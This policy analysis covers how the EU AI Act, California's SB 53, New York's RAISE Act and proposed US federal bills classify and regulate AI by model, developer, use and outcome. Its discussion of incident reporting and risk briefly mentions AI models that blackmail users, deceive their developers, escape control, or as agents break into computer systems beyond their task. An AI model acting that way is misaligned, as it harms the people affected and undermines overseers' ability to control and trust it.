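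A threshold that is too low mostly creates paperwork. It is more worrying if a dangerous model stays below the threshold because some of the computation behind its abilities isn't counted. Developers add a lot of ability after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning, and the Commission counts the computation this takes, including computation used to generate examples that the developer then discards. But in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger "parent" model, it doesn't count the computation used to train the parent. A small model can therefore gain much of its parent's ability while its own total stays far below the 10²⁵ threshold.

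Computation at run time does not count toward the EU's threshold. A reasoning model may do better without further training by working through many steps, or by making several attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all the existing threshold rules it reviews are based on training alone. It suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length. The reasoning model would then be ten times under the EU's threshold while matching an ability of a model ten times over it. The hundredfold gap is best read as an illustration, but the problem is real. Customers who pay for longer reasoning also partly decide how capable the model is. The Commission could designate a model that falls below the threshold, but somebody would first have to notice what it can do.

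The Act less clearly excludes models that a company keeps for its own use. Its duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the market, but Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act. Whether the Act covers these models matters to the argument about dangerous abilities, because an agent can do damage inside its developer's own network.

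### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's amino acid sequence, part of its three-dimensional structure or some keywords about its function, and the model predicts what is missing. Researchers can use it to design new proteins and test thousands of variants on a computer. The company offers versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters through an online service with safety filters, and anyone can download a version with 1.4 billion.

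Qureshi and colleagues worry that the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based this on the model's documentation and their own judgment, and ran no experiments. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

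Even if it were proven, the EU's systemic-risk duties would probably not apply to ESM3, because they cover only general-purpose models. The Commission's test requires a model to generate language or to make images or video from text, and by "language" it appears to mean human language. Its guidelines also exclude models that only simulate physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. There is still a case for including ESM3, because it can do several distinct tasks within biology and the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider, so lawmakers seem to have had such models in mind.

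The amount of computation used in training may be a further obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest version, about ten times the 10²³ line for general-purpose models. But they also report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data, which by the Commission's formula give about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth as much. The higher number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, one of their proposals, dropping the language requirement from the guidelines, would bring in that version, which is behind safety filters, but not the smallest one, which anyone can download. The Commission could still include the smallest version because of what it can do, since the 10²³ line is only an indication.

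Their other proposals include EU export controls on biological models and a broader reading of "generality" that would let the Commission designate ESM3 now. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longest, but it would deal with the underlying problem that a model has to be versatile before the rules on danger apply.

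Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their proposal. They reasoned that someone who trains a model to find toxic molecules can at least foresee the harm, so more targeted laws would fit better. That reasoning does not apply easily to ESM3, because a tool that researchers use to design treatments may also help an attacker.

Classifying ESM3 now would do little about the copies people have already downloaded, because the usual safeguard, restricting access, works only before release. For the open version, the physical checks that Wang and colleagues favor, such as screening orders for biological materials, are probably more useful. Model rules could do more about ESM3's successors if the Commission decides which ones are covered before their developers publish the weights.

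## The case for regulating developers and outcomes

Rules on uses and rules on models both require someone to classify the technology before any duty applies, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. Two other approaches depend less on classification. One puts duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI. The other holds people responsible for how they use AI, or for the harm they cause with it, largely through existing laws.

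### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a frontier AI law should apply to developers based on their spending. Ball has since worked at the White House science office. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American firms build AI at the frontier.

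One objection to computation thresholds is that reasoning models weaken the link between training computation and ability. Another is that computation is hard to count. Training runs often fail and restart, and lawmakers have to decide whether the wasted computation counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation used to run it might count as training. If an AI above the threshold invents a more efficient design, lawmakers must also decide whether a model built on that design is covered. Two states could answer these questions differently, and the same model would then be regulated in only one of them.

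A law could apply to models with specified dangerous abilities instead of using a numerical threshold. But it would then cover only developers who found such abilities, which would give developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because most of what the public knows about the risks comes from developers' own tests.

Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Neither is very alarming alone, but the company could end up using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug maker's actions don't usually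 make a drug riskier after it ships, so regulating drugs one at a time makes more sense.

Supporters of regulating developers and outcomes agree with supporters of model rules that rules on uses come too late for some dangers, such as a model that blackmails its users. They add that rules on uses can be expensive. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions that could affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is a fair criticism of the bill, though a narrower definition would mostly fix the problem. The "principal basis" test in the US federal rules would probably exclude the advertisement.

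Perhaps the most practical argument for regulating developers is that regulators would not have to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a rule that applies to each new model must say what counts as one. A rule for companies could instead require a report every few months on any major abilities or dangerous tendencies the developer has found in anything it trains, stores or runs.

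The proposal does little to protect a claimant whom the benefits office refused with a chatbot's help. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave out software with a single task, such as processing insurance claims, and accept that some rules on uses may be justified. Their proposal is mainly an alternative to the rules on models, and the claimant would still need some other protection.

### California and New York

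Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said the bill set strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which has a computation threshold and no test of where people use the AI. Its duties are much lighter, however, and Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a pared-back successor to the vetoed bill.

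*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

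Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. A danger is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, a crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model escaping control. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on use.

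The whistleblower rules forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report serious dangers or violations. They cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

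New York took longer to settle its version, the RAISE Act. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, as well as some models distilled from a frontier model, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as a move toward California's law. It also dropped the wording on distilled models, which the EU's computation count also misses.

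The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds but differs in several other ways.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Mostly since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with full duties | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
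| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act |
| Filing with the state | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

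These laws regulate partly by company and partly by model. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a design in which training one very large model brings the whole company under the rules, and they see it as a possible step toward a trigger based purely on the company. California's law only partly follows this design. The framework it requires must cover internal governance and security, but it applies to the developer's frontier models. It need not cover a cheap, capable model that a large developer also sells if that model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

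### Federal preemption

A federal law could preempt, or override, SB 53. Congress has come close to seriously debating preemption several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that interfere with a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on the courts.

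In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, so a law like New York City's on hiring software would probably survive. The three state laws on developers would be most at risk of being blocked. The bill would put duties similar to theirs into federal law and add licensed outside auditors.

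The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill brings back tiers but applies them to companies. Developers in each tier would also have to meet the duties of the tiers below, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders against a developer if a catastrophe looked imminent (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

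Congress does not appear to have passed any of these by early December 2026, so the state laws stand.

Officials have also considered a self-regulatory organization, similar to the one that oversees US stockbrokers. A Lawfare article describes a body that every frontier developer would have to join and whose rules would have the force of law. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling, but the article argues that careful governance design can limit both risks.

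### Small companies with capable models

Rules triggered by company size miss small developers. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The protein model ESM3 is an early example of this problem. Even if California counted it as general-purpose, its reported training computation is about a hundred times too low for SB 53 to cover it.

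The revenue test creates another gap. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue yet could train a very large model without having to write a safety framework. It would still have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A trigger based on spending would cover this company, so on this point Ball and Ramakrishnan's version looks better than the one lawmakers chose.

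They answer the broader objection only in part. They argue that the leading firms will still pose special risks even if dangerous abilities spread, so rules for those firms remain necessary. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. Because strict limits on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, they favor investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack.

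Supporters of regulating developers are less worried that a company would split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid regulation. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and there are so few frontier firms that evasion would be obvious. California and New York already add affiliates' revenue together.

### Liability and existing law

Liability law does not depend on tiers or thresholds. Under US tort law, a company that injures someone by failing to take reasonable care may have to pay damages, whether it relied on a general-purpose model, a narrow tool or an employee. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful, and no regulator has to work out in advance which precautions make sense.

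SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care into California law. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) points out that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm. New York's act gives individuals no right to sue under it. Both laws leave ordinary tort claims in place. Ball has suggested shielding developers from some claims over customers' misuse if they accept oversight from licensed private bodies. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary on that plan, says Ball intends it to be temporary. His co-author Ramakrishnan disagrees with him about how far regulation should displace tort law.

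Sector law works similarly. An employer that discriminates breaks the law whatever tool it uses. Applicants can sometimes bring a claim against the tool's seller too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

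It is hard to prove that bias caused a particular rejection. Suppose screening software rejects 30 of every 100 applicants with foreign names and 20 of every 100 equally qualified applicants with other names. About ten of the 30 rejections are due to bias, but nothing in any one file shows which ten. If each applicant had to prove that bias was more likely than not the reason, all 30 would lose, because the chance for each is one in three. US discrimination law lets applicants rely on the difference between groups instead, and the employer then has to justify its method. But somebody first has to collect the numbers, which is the purpose of New York City's audit. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases based on group differences low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

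The EU has eased the burden of proof for some harms. Its revised product liability directive includes software, and lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job or a refused benefit. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

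Liability also works poorly for catastrophes, since a company that caused $50 billion in damage might go bankrupt before paying for all of it.

### Reporting incidents

Mandatory incident reports are a middle course, since they come after something has gone wrong but can warn regulators before it happens on a larger scale. Their usefulness depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Under both state laws, the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers and copied patient records might well fall outside all of these categories.

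A hiring tool that wrongly rejected 10,000 people would certainly fall outside a narrow definition of a serious incident. The EU's definition is wider because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The June 2026 federal draft would not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it leaves out deception.

California and New York keep incident reports out of public records and will publish anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, but a hospital or benefits office may not learn that the model it uses was involved in an incident.

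### Usage policies as private tiers

Companies that sell access to models already have something like risk tiers in their contracts. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 bans some uses, such as developing weapons. It also forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, insurance, migration and essential government services. These areas closely resemble those in Annex III of the EU's AI Act. Most other uses have no special conditions.

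Anthropic's policy of September 2025 has a similar middle group, which includes legal, medical, financial and employment uses. A qualified professional must review the output, and the customer must tell people that it is using AI. Anthropic applies these conditions only when the output goes to consumers, so they may not cover an employer that uses Claude internally to compare candidates.

For the benefits office, the OpenAI policy would allow the letters and require a human to review the recommendations on claims. The review requirement applies as soon as caseworkers start asking for recommendations, without anyone having to reclassify the software. However, a claimant has no rights under a contract between the office and the software company. The company can rewrite its policy at any time, and it loses a customer if it enforces the policy strictly. SB 53 adds little pressure, because California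 can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework but not simply for leaving its usage policy unenforced.

### Watching what people do

A provider can enforce its policy only if it knows what customers are doing, and cloud services give it an unusually good view. Providers run automated checks for banned uses and publish reports on accounts they have closed, along with some usage statistics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and the economist David Deming, applied automated classifiers to about a million sampled conversations and found that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. The study covered consumer accounts and excluded business accounts, where employers and public offices would be more likely to appear.

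Monitoring use also means handling private information. To find out that caseworkers were deciding benefit claims with its chatbot, a provider would have to process claimants' medical and income details without their consent. In December 2024 Anthropic described a method, Clio, that reduces this problem. A model summarizes each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small, and analysts see descriptions of the remaining groups. This works well for discovering that many people use a chatbot for benefit claims, but the published totals do not identify which offices use it without human review. Some business customers also arrange for the provider to keep none of their data.

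Regulators could ask for these totals, and would then learn of new uses much sooner than through an annual review of a list. The totals would leave out models that people download and run on their own computers. A developer can put conditions in the license for such a model, as Meta did with Llama, but it receives no record of what anyone types. An office worried about privacy has a good reason to choose a downloaded model, so sensitive decisions may be among the uses that providers are least able to see.

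## Whether a general-purpose system has an intended purpose

EU law bases a product's risk tier on the purpose its provider gives it, which is hard to identify for a chatbot sold as useful for everything. If that claim covers hiring and benefit decisions, nearly every office assistant is high-risk. Otherwise hardly any are, and the heavy duties pass to whichever customer first puts one to a risky use. US federal rules avoid this problem because agencies classify their own uses, whatever the vendor says about the product, but the agencies then have far more uses than they can list.

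### Purpose and misuse in EU law

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of its use, by what the provider's materials specify. An inspector can therefore determine the intended purpose largely from those documents. A company that tells recruiters its tool finds the best candidates can't escape the high-risk tier by calling it a text formatter in its technical file.

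The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that the provider could still expect, given how people behave. Suppose a company sells software that only schedules job interviews, and managers start rejecting applicants who are slow to pick a time. The company could perhaps have foreseen this, but the software stays out of the high-risk tier because the company did not sell it for judging applicants. Providers of systems that are already high-risk must cover foreseeable misuse in their risk assessments.

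If a caseworker's question about a benefit claim is an intended use, the chatbot therefore belongs in the high-risk tier from the day it goes on sale, but if the question is misuse, the company that sold the chatbot owes none of the high-risk duties.

### Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

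Paragraph 10 repeats the distinction between purpose and misuse. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and uses unambiguously, and describe each context if there are several. Paragraph 12 contains the rule for chatbots. The provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents count as evidence of the intended purpose. If they present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk, especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

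A provider whose terms forbid high-risk uses is still subject to the high-risk rules if its examples or marketing promote those uses. Limits have to be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

Paragraph 13 leaves the assessment to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities. Paragraph 14 refers everyone else to Article 25. Besides covering changes of purpose, that article gives an organization the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or modifies one substantially.

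Helberger and Diakopoulos worried that providers could avoid high-risk classification by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions. The Commission has made this considerably harder, but in doing so it has moved much closer to treating every chatbot as high-risk.

The European Commission does not place a system in the high-risk tier on ability alone. In a footnote on recruitment, it gives the example of software that evaluates bids for contracts. Such software is not high-risk merely because it could in theory assess a self-employed bidder, provided that it does not in effect assess the person instead of the bid. A provider with a narrow product can therefore stay out of that tier by describing the product narrowly. This is harder for chatbot companies, which market their products for a wide range of uses.

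The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) applies paragraph 12 to products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the legal assistant Harvey. The firm thinks the draft in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that this may be hard to rebut because many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Legal research is the weakest of these examples because, under the draft, software that lawyers use on behalf of their clients falls outside the high-risk category for justice, which covers tools for courts and similar bodies. A company selling only to law firms would have far fewer high-risk uses to exclude than one selling to everybody.

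Existing usage policies would not be enough to keep the large chatbots out of the high-risk category. OpenAI requires human review for high-stakes decisions, which in effect permits these uses if somebody checks the output. But under paragraph 70 of the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within the high-risk list, and under paragraph 71, a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. On that reasoning, a policy like OpenAI's helps to show that ChatGPT's intended purpose includes high-risk uses.

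### The office chatbot under paragraph 12 and Article 25

The benefits office's chatbot shows how paragraph 12 and Article 25 fit together. In every row below, caseworkers ask it whether to approve claims. The software is the same in all rows but the last.

| How the software company presents the chatbot | Tier when the office buys it | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant for all office work, with no limits on use | High-risk | The software company |
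| The same advertising, plus a line in the terms forbidding benefit decisions | Probably still high-risk | The software company |
| An assistant for letters and document searches, with high-risk uses excluded in all materials | Not high-risk | The office, once it changes the purpose |
| A specialized tool for assessing benefit claims | High-risk | The software company |

The top row gives the most sensible result for claimants, since the company that built the chatbot is responsible for it. But the tier applies to the system, so it would also cover an office that used the chatbot only to write letters. On a literal reading, that office would have to assign trained people to oversee the software, keep its logs and assess its effects on fundamental rights.

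Providers of high-risk systems must test them for accuracy against their intended purposes and state the results in the instructions. If a company's assistant were intended for every high-risk use, the company would need tests for marking exams, ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness, assessing asylum applications and many other tasks. It could use a few general benchmarks instead, but then a tier based on uses would have the same weakness that Wang and colleagues see in rules for general-purpose models.

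The exemptions for minor tasks would not help much, because the Commission looks at the tasks the provider intends the system to perform. A company that sells an assistant for all office work can hardly show that the assistant's tasks are narrow.

In the third row, the duties move to the office, which would need a risk management system, technical documentation and evidence about training data it has never seen. To address this, Article 25 requires the original provider to give the new one information, technical access and other help, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps the company out of the high-risk tier would therefore usually free it from having to help the office.

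This outcome seems fair to the company, because the office ignored clear written limits and a company that sells a letter-writing tool should not have to prepare for every other way a customer might use it. But it does little for claimants, because an office that cannot examine the model is unlikely to find out whether its recommendations disadvantage some of them. The practical remedy is for the office to stop using the chatbot on claims.

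It is unsettled whether typing a question into a chatbot changes its intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should give more detail on when each of its conditions applies. The rule on names could also surprise some public bodies, which may well give an internal chatbot their own name and logo. If paragraph 12 already makes the chatbot high-risk, a public body that does this becomes its provider even if staff use it only to write letters, although a contract with the software company can allocate the duties differently.

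### Why exclusions are hard to build into software

A company might try to back up a written exclusion by making the chatbot refuse high-risk requests, but two of the Commission's examples suggest that this would be difficult. Under the draft, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions to help a recruiter make a shortlist is high-risk, but a tool that compares an applicant's CV with a vacancy and suggests improvements to the applicant is not. The recruiter and the applicant could both paste the same two documents into a chatbot and ask how well the person fits the job. Unless the chatbot knew who was asking, it would have to refuse both of them or neither.

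This is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the text of a phishing email does not reveal its purpose. Model providers do know something about their business customers, so they could sell employers a version with stricter limits. That would work better for a company's personnel department than for a public office where the same staff write letters and decide claims.

Summaries of job applications are harder to classify. The European Commission accepts that software may be doing only preparatory work if it converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories without assessing anyone. Suitability scores and profiles that affect who reaches the shortlist are high-risk. A plain summary falls between these cases because it has to leave things out. If the chatbot drops an applicant's explanation for a two-year career break, the manager may see the break but not the reason for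 it.

In the draft's examples from the courts, a tool that transcribes hearings is outside the high-risk tier, but that could change if AI then summarizes or selects the key arguments for the judge. By analogy, a summary that picks out a job applicant's strengths and weaknesses probably counts as high-risk, while an unaltered list of previous jobs may not.

### What industry and civil society want changed

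The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to businesses, objects strongly to paragraph 12. In its 15 July response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose systems. It wants a customer that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk task to be treated as having changed the tool's purpose, and so to take on the provider's duties under Article 25. It points out that providers may be unable to see or control how customers use their products.

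The wording of the Act gives this argument some support. Article 25 mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until somebody else turns them into high-risk ones, so lawmakers assumed that such systems exist. Under paragraph 12, the only such systems would be those whose providers had consistently excluded high-risk uses. But Article 75, as adopted in 2024, refers to general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, and provides for authorities to check whether they comply. Lawmakers therefore seem to have also expected some general-purpose systems to be high-risk as sold.

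The association's solution goes too far the other way. It proposes keeping a system out of the high-risk tier if it is clearly presented as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Any chatbot company could meet that test by writing one sentence, and the duties would then fall on customers such as the benefits office. The association's request for examples of adequate limits is more reasonable, since the draft explains at length which exclusions do not work but gives no example of one that does.

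In September, BSA (2026) repeated its complaint, this time arguing that the draft makes general-purpose systems high-risk whenever a provider fails to prevent a possible high-risk use by others. This overstates paragraph 12, under which providers mainly need to set clear and consistent limits in their materials.

DIHK's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry's response, argues that paragraph 12 makes it difficult to tell an intended purpose from foreseeable misuse because it relies partly on what is "reasonably foreseeable". The Act defines foreseeable misuse as a use outside the intended purpose. If the maker of an office assistant never mentions benefit claims, a caseworker's question about a claim is still foreseeable, but that alone cannot make it an intended use, or the Act's distinction would disappear.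 The Commission would likely answer that the intended purpose follows mainly from the maker's broad presentation of the system, and that foreseeability only supports that conclusion. It would help if the final text made this explicit.

The chamber also asks for sample wording, a checklist and a simple template for self-assessment. It wants authorities to punish only deliberate misrepresentation, and to let companies that document their systems honestly rely on their own assessment. That would reassure small firms but leave authorities little leverage over a company that was sincerely wrong about what its chatbot was for.

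CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarizes the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organization. The centre notes that general-purpose AI may become high-risk when an organization deploys it, even if the original provider did not intend this, and asks the Commission to specify when the deployer takes on the provider's duties. It also criticizes several examples in the draft that seem to let human oversight exempt a system from the high-risk tier, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Software companies and rights groups both want a clearer Article 25, although they would probably disagree about when the provider's duties should pass to the deployer.

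The consultation closed on 23 July. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026, and its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described them as a draft in September. The Annex III rules do not start until December 2027, but companies are deciding now how to describe the products they will be selling then, so the delay is already a problem.

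According to the German chamber, an unclear purpose also makes it harder to apply the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market. Under the draft, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. A company could reasonably ask whether an all-purpose assistant that happens to have public offices among its customers is "meant for" them.

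### Linked systems and agents

Office chatbots increasingly work with other software, for example by searching a database, reading a mailbox and passing the results to another program. A company could try to avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a job into steps that each look harmless, so paragraph 75 of the draft treats linked AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to agents that coordinate their actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

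The Commission illustrates this with software for judges who handle many similar cases. One part extracts facts from each claim and groups the claims by type, which on its own could be exempt as preparatory work. Other parts search earlier decisions for similar reasoning and suggest text for the ruling. Together the parts are high-risk, and the one that extracts facts loses its exemption. Paragraph 76 still exempts procedural functions that are separable and do not feed into the examination of a case.

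Suppose the benefits office connects its chatbot to the claims database and to a program that flags claims that seem to break the rules. The chatbot then drafts a letter refusing each flagged claim, and a caseworker signs it. Writing letters was harmless when the caseworker had already decided the claim, but here the draft largely determines the outcome. The Commission would probably treat the whole chain as one high-risk system, and the office would probably be the provider because it put the chain together for its own use.

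This seems right for a chain that somebody designed, but it is less clear for an agent that chooses its own steps. A manager might tell an agent to "clear the backlog", and the agent might decide to sort claims by how likely they are to fail and leave the weakest until last. No one specified that purpose in any document. If the provider sold the agent as suitable for all office work, paragraph 12 would cover it anyway. If the provider sold it only for filing, the provider did not intend the ranking and nobody at the office chose it. The draft does not explain whose intention counts in such a case.

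DIHK objects that "material influence" is too vague for companies to know where one system ends and another begins, especially when agents from different vendors work alongside open-source components and simple rule-based tools. It adds that many agents only move information between programs or handle documents, and people make the final decisions. It also fears that if the combined system profiles people, each component might count as high-risk, since profiling rules out the exemptions.

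BSA claims that under the draft any AI system becomes high-risk if another company in the supply chain combines it with high-risk tools. But paragraph 75 classifies the combination, and the company that assembles it would normally be responsible for it. A component maker still has reason to worry, because its customer will want documents and test results for the component, and the maker may never have planned for that use.

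### The US list of common uses

Copilot has no tier of its own under the US federal rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or provide a benefit to the public. This definition suits general-purpose products in principle, because the same chatbot can be high-impact in one office and not in another. But an agency that gives a chatbot to 10,000 people may have thousands of scenarios, and many will last a few minutes.

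OMB concluded that it would be "impracticable" to require individual reports on every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI. The law still requires agencies to account for these uses, so OMB listed 20 common ones that an agency can report together, and only once each even if many offices have them. The list includes writing first drafts, improving wording, summarizing long reports, using AI tools in word processors, making charts and editing pictures. It also covers sorting email, scheduling meetings, transcribing or summarizing them, managing social media posts, selecting news, writing code, running cybersecurity controls, handling help desk tickets and searching agency information. The remaining uses are logging time, cataloguing storage rooms, planning routes, booking travel and unlocking phones by face recognition.

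Agencies had to certify these uses to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. They must still list every high-impact use individually, even if it relies on an ordinary commercial product.

OMB's 2025 memo left open how to treat a chatbot built into a word processor, and the list helps answer that question. The reporting guidance puts AI tools in word processors on the common list, but other AI can need an individual entry even when it is embedded in another product. If the benefits office were a federal agency, its word processor's chatbot would be on the common list while staff used it to write letters. Once the chatbot became a principal basis for decisions on claims, the office would have to give it an individual entry.

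An individual entry can have up to 23 fields, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the vendor and whether it uses personal information. An entry for a high-impact use in full operation has nine more fields on safeguards. The common list shows the public only that the agency has some use of that kind.

That makes sense for storage rooms and travel bookings, but several other items could hide a high-impact use. The item on meetings also covers transcribing or summarizing interviews, which might be with job applicants or people seeking benefits. Sorting incoming email by priority is routine in most offices, but in one that receives urgent requests for help, it may determine who waits. "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" could include summarizing a medical assessment in a disability claim. In each case the official has to notice that an everyday task has become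 part of a decision about a person. OMB tells agencies to report a use when unsure, but an official who thinks of the task as "summarizing" may see no reason for doubt.

### Copilot at Oak Ridge

The Energy Department listed two products as if they were uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported in April 2026 that the department had listed Copilot for Microsoft 365, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents, as high-impact uses in operation at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In the inventory it posted around the deadline for applying safeguards, the department changed both to not high-impact, so the minimum practices no longer applied to them. It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

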